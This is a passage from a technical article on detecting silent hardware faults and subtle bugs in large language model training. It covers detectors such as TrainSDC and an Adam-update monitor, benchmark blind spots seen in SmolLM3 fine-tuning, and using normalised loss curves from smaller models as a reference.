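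A bit-for-bit comparison doesn't work for testing a new optimizer, batch size or number format, because these change the numbers by design. It also doesn't show whether a mismatch matters for the finished model. And a fault may not recur when engineers repeat the run. One fault appeared in a job on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the repeat left out the faulty machine.

### Fine-tuning and compression trials

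To compare how well two models tolerate later changes, we can make the same change to both and subtract:

[L(θ_B after the change) − L(θ_B)] − [L(θ_A after the change) − L(θ_A)]

Rounding the weights or adding a little random noise requires no training, only a few passes through held-out text. Fine-tuning takes more compute because each model needs several learning rates and several seeds, but a few short trials still take very little compared with pretraining. The results apply only to the tasks and formats tested, and a model that works at 8 bits may still fail at 4.

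Benchmarks can miss obvious faults after fine-tuning. Hugging Face's engineers fine-tuned SmolLM3 on conversations that included instructions to play a character, and the benchmark scores looked fine. They found a problem only by talking to the model, when they asked it to talk like a pirate and it didn't. A bug had deleted the character instructions from every training example, and fixing it made no difference to the benchmark scores.

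### Automatic fault detectors

Several systems published in 2026 look for hardware faults during training. They can catch an error before it affects the weights, which no test of the finished model can do.

Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of Adam's updates. At each step they take the root-mean-square update in each group of weights and keep the largest value, Rₜ. The detector raises an alarm if the change in Rₜ since the last step exceeds

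μ / (α√ΔG)

Here μ is the average change during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With the paper's setting of α = 0.05, a rise of 4 in the norm sets the threshold at 10μ, and a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. After an alarm, the software recomputes the step. A higher α detects more faults but causes more needless recomputation.

In the main experiment, injected faults occurred about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps and raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12 nats. With the detector, the final loss returned to its fault-free value at all three model sizes, and training slowed by about 1 per cent or less. The test somewhat favoured the detector because the injected faults never recurred during recomputation, whereas a chip with a permanent defect might produce the same error again.

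Xia and colleagues found that some of the most damaging faults barely affect the loss at first. These occur in the calculation of queries and keys, which an attention head uses to compare tokens. Faults elsewhere in the forward pass mostly caused a larger but temporary jump in loss. TrainSDC therefore computes the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the two results. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks whether signals on one chip grow much more than on the others.

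The table shows the share of forward-pass faults that TrainSDC detected, depending on how many numbers each fault corrupted:

| Model | 10 numbers | 1,000 numbers | 100,000 numbers | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 43 per cent | 84 per cent | 86 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 41 per cent | 69 per cent | 78 per cent | 6.8 per cent |

It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps and caught every fault in the queries and keys. Most of the faults it missed were in other parts of attention and in layer outputs. In the backward pass, TrainSDC multiplies the loss by a power of two, which makes a flipped bit more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it, and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. It doesn't try to detect faults there. Training diverged without these protections. With all of them, final losses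 stayed within 0.0007 nats of the fault-free runs, even with 100,000 corrupted numbers per fault.

These detection rates come from simulated faults, and real faults can appear under narrower conditions. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that defective chips often pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. The paper's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, therefore repeats the exact workload and data that triggered the failure, and it has handled 40 incidents at ByteDance. A lighter version of OpGuard, which checks only the data that chips exchange, found 21 faulty machines that had passed their manufacturers' tests, while slowing training by at most about 1 per cent. Nobody knows how many faulty machines it missed, so this count doesn't give a detection rate. Lei, Zheng and colleagues describe another system, AEGIS, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. It uses a sensor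 followed by a verifier.

Computing everything twice would be the most thorough check, but it would roughly double the computation. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, reduces this overhead by using work that large training runs already do. To save memory, these runs often discard the results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Comparing the two versions checks the forward pass with little extra computation.

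### How much the loss can still reveal

The loss is among the most sensitive of these measures when compared with a suitable reference. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiment, the injected faults raised it by at least 40 times the seed spread. Benchmark accuracy often varies by whole percentage points between runs, so detecting a change with it would require a much larger effect or many more questions.

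The noise in a loss curve can also be informative. Before the seed problem, Hugging Face's engineers noticed that SmolLM3's loss had become noisier after they changed the data-loading software. The new software was reading long documents in order, so one poor-quality code file could fill a whole batch. They reshuffled the text before restarting.

A training run often takes too much compute to repeat, but smaller models may provide a reference for it. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) plots each model's loss, divided by its own final loss, against the fraction of training completed. Plotted this way, the curves for models of different sizes almost coincide. When the learning rate decays to zero, they can agree more closely than curves from two runs of the same model with different random seeds normally do, for as much as the last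 half of training.

This is possible because a run that is slightly unlucky late in training tends to stay unlucky until the end. Suppose the loss at some point is a fraction ε above its average over seeds, and the final loss is a fraction ε′ above its own average. Dividing one by the other leaves an error of about ε − ε′. If both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the ratio is

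σ√(2(1 − ρ))

This is smaller than σ whenever ρ is above 0.5. With ρ = 0.9, it is 0.45σ.

An engineer could therefore train a few small models, plot their common curve and look for departures in the large run that ordinary seed noise would otherwise hide. A fault that begins partway through should change the curve's shape. But the calculation divides by the final loss, which the engineer would have to forecast during the run. The division also hides any fault that raises the whole curve by the same proportion. The reused seed in SmolLM3 was there from the first step and kept the loss consistently higher, so this test might have missed it.
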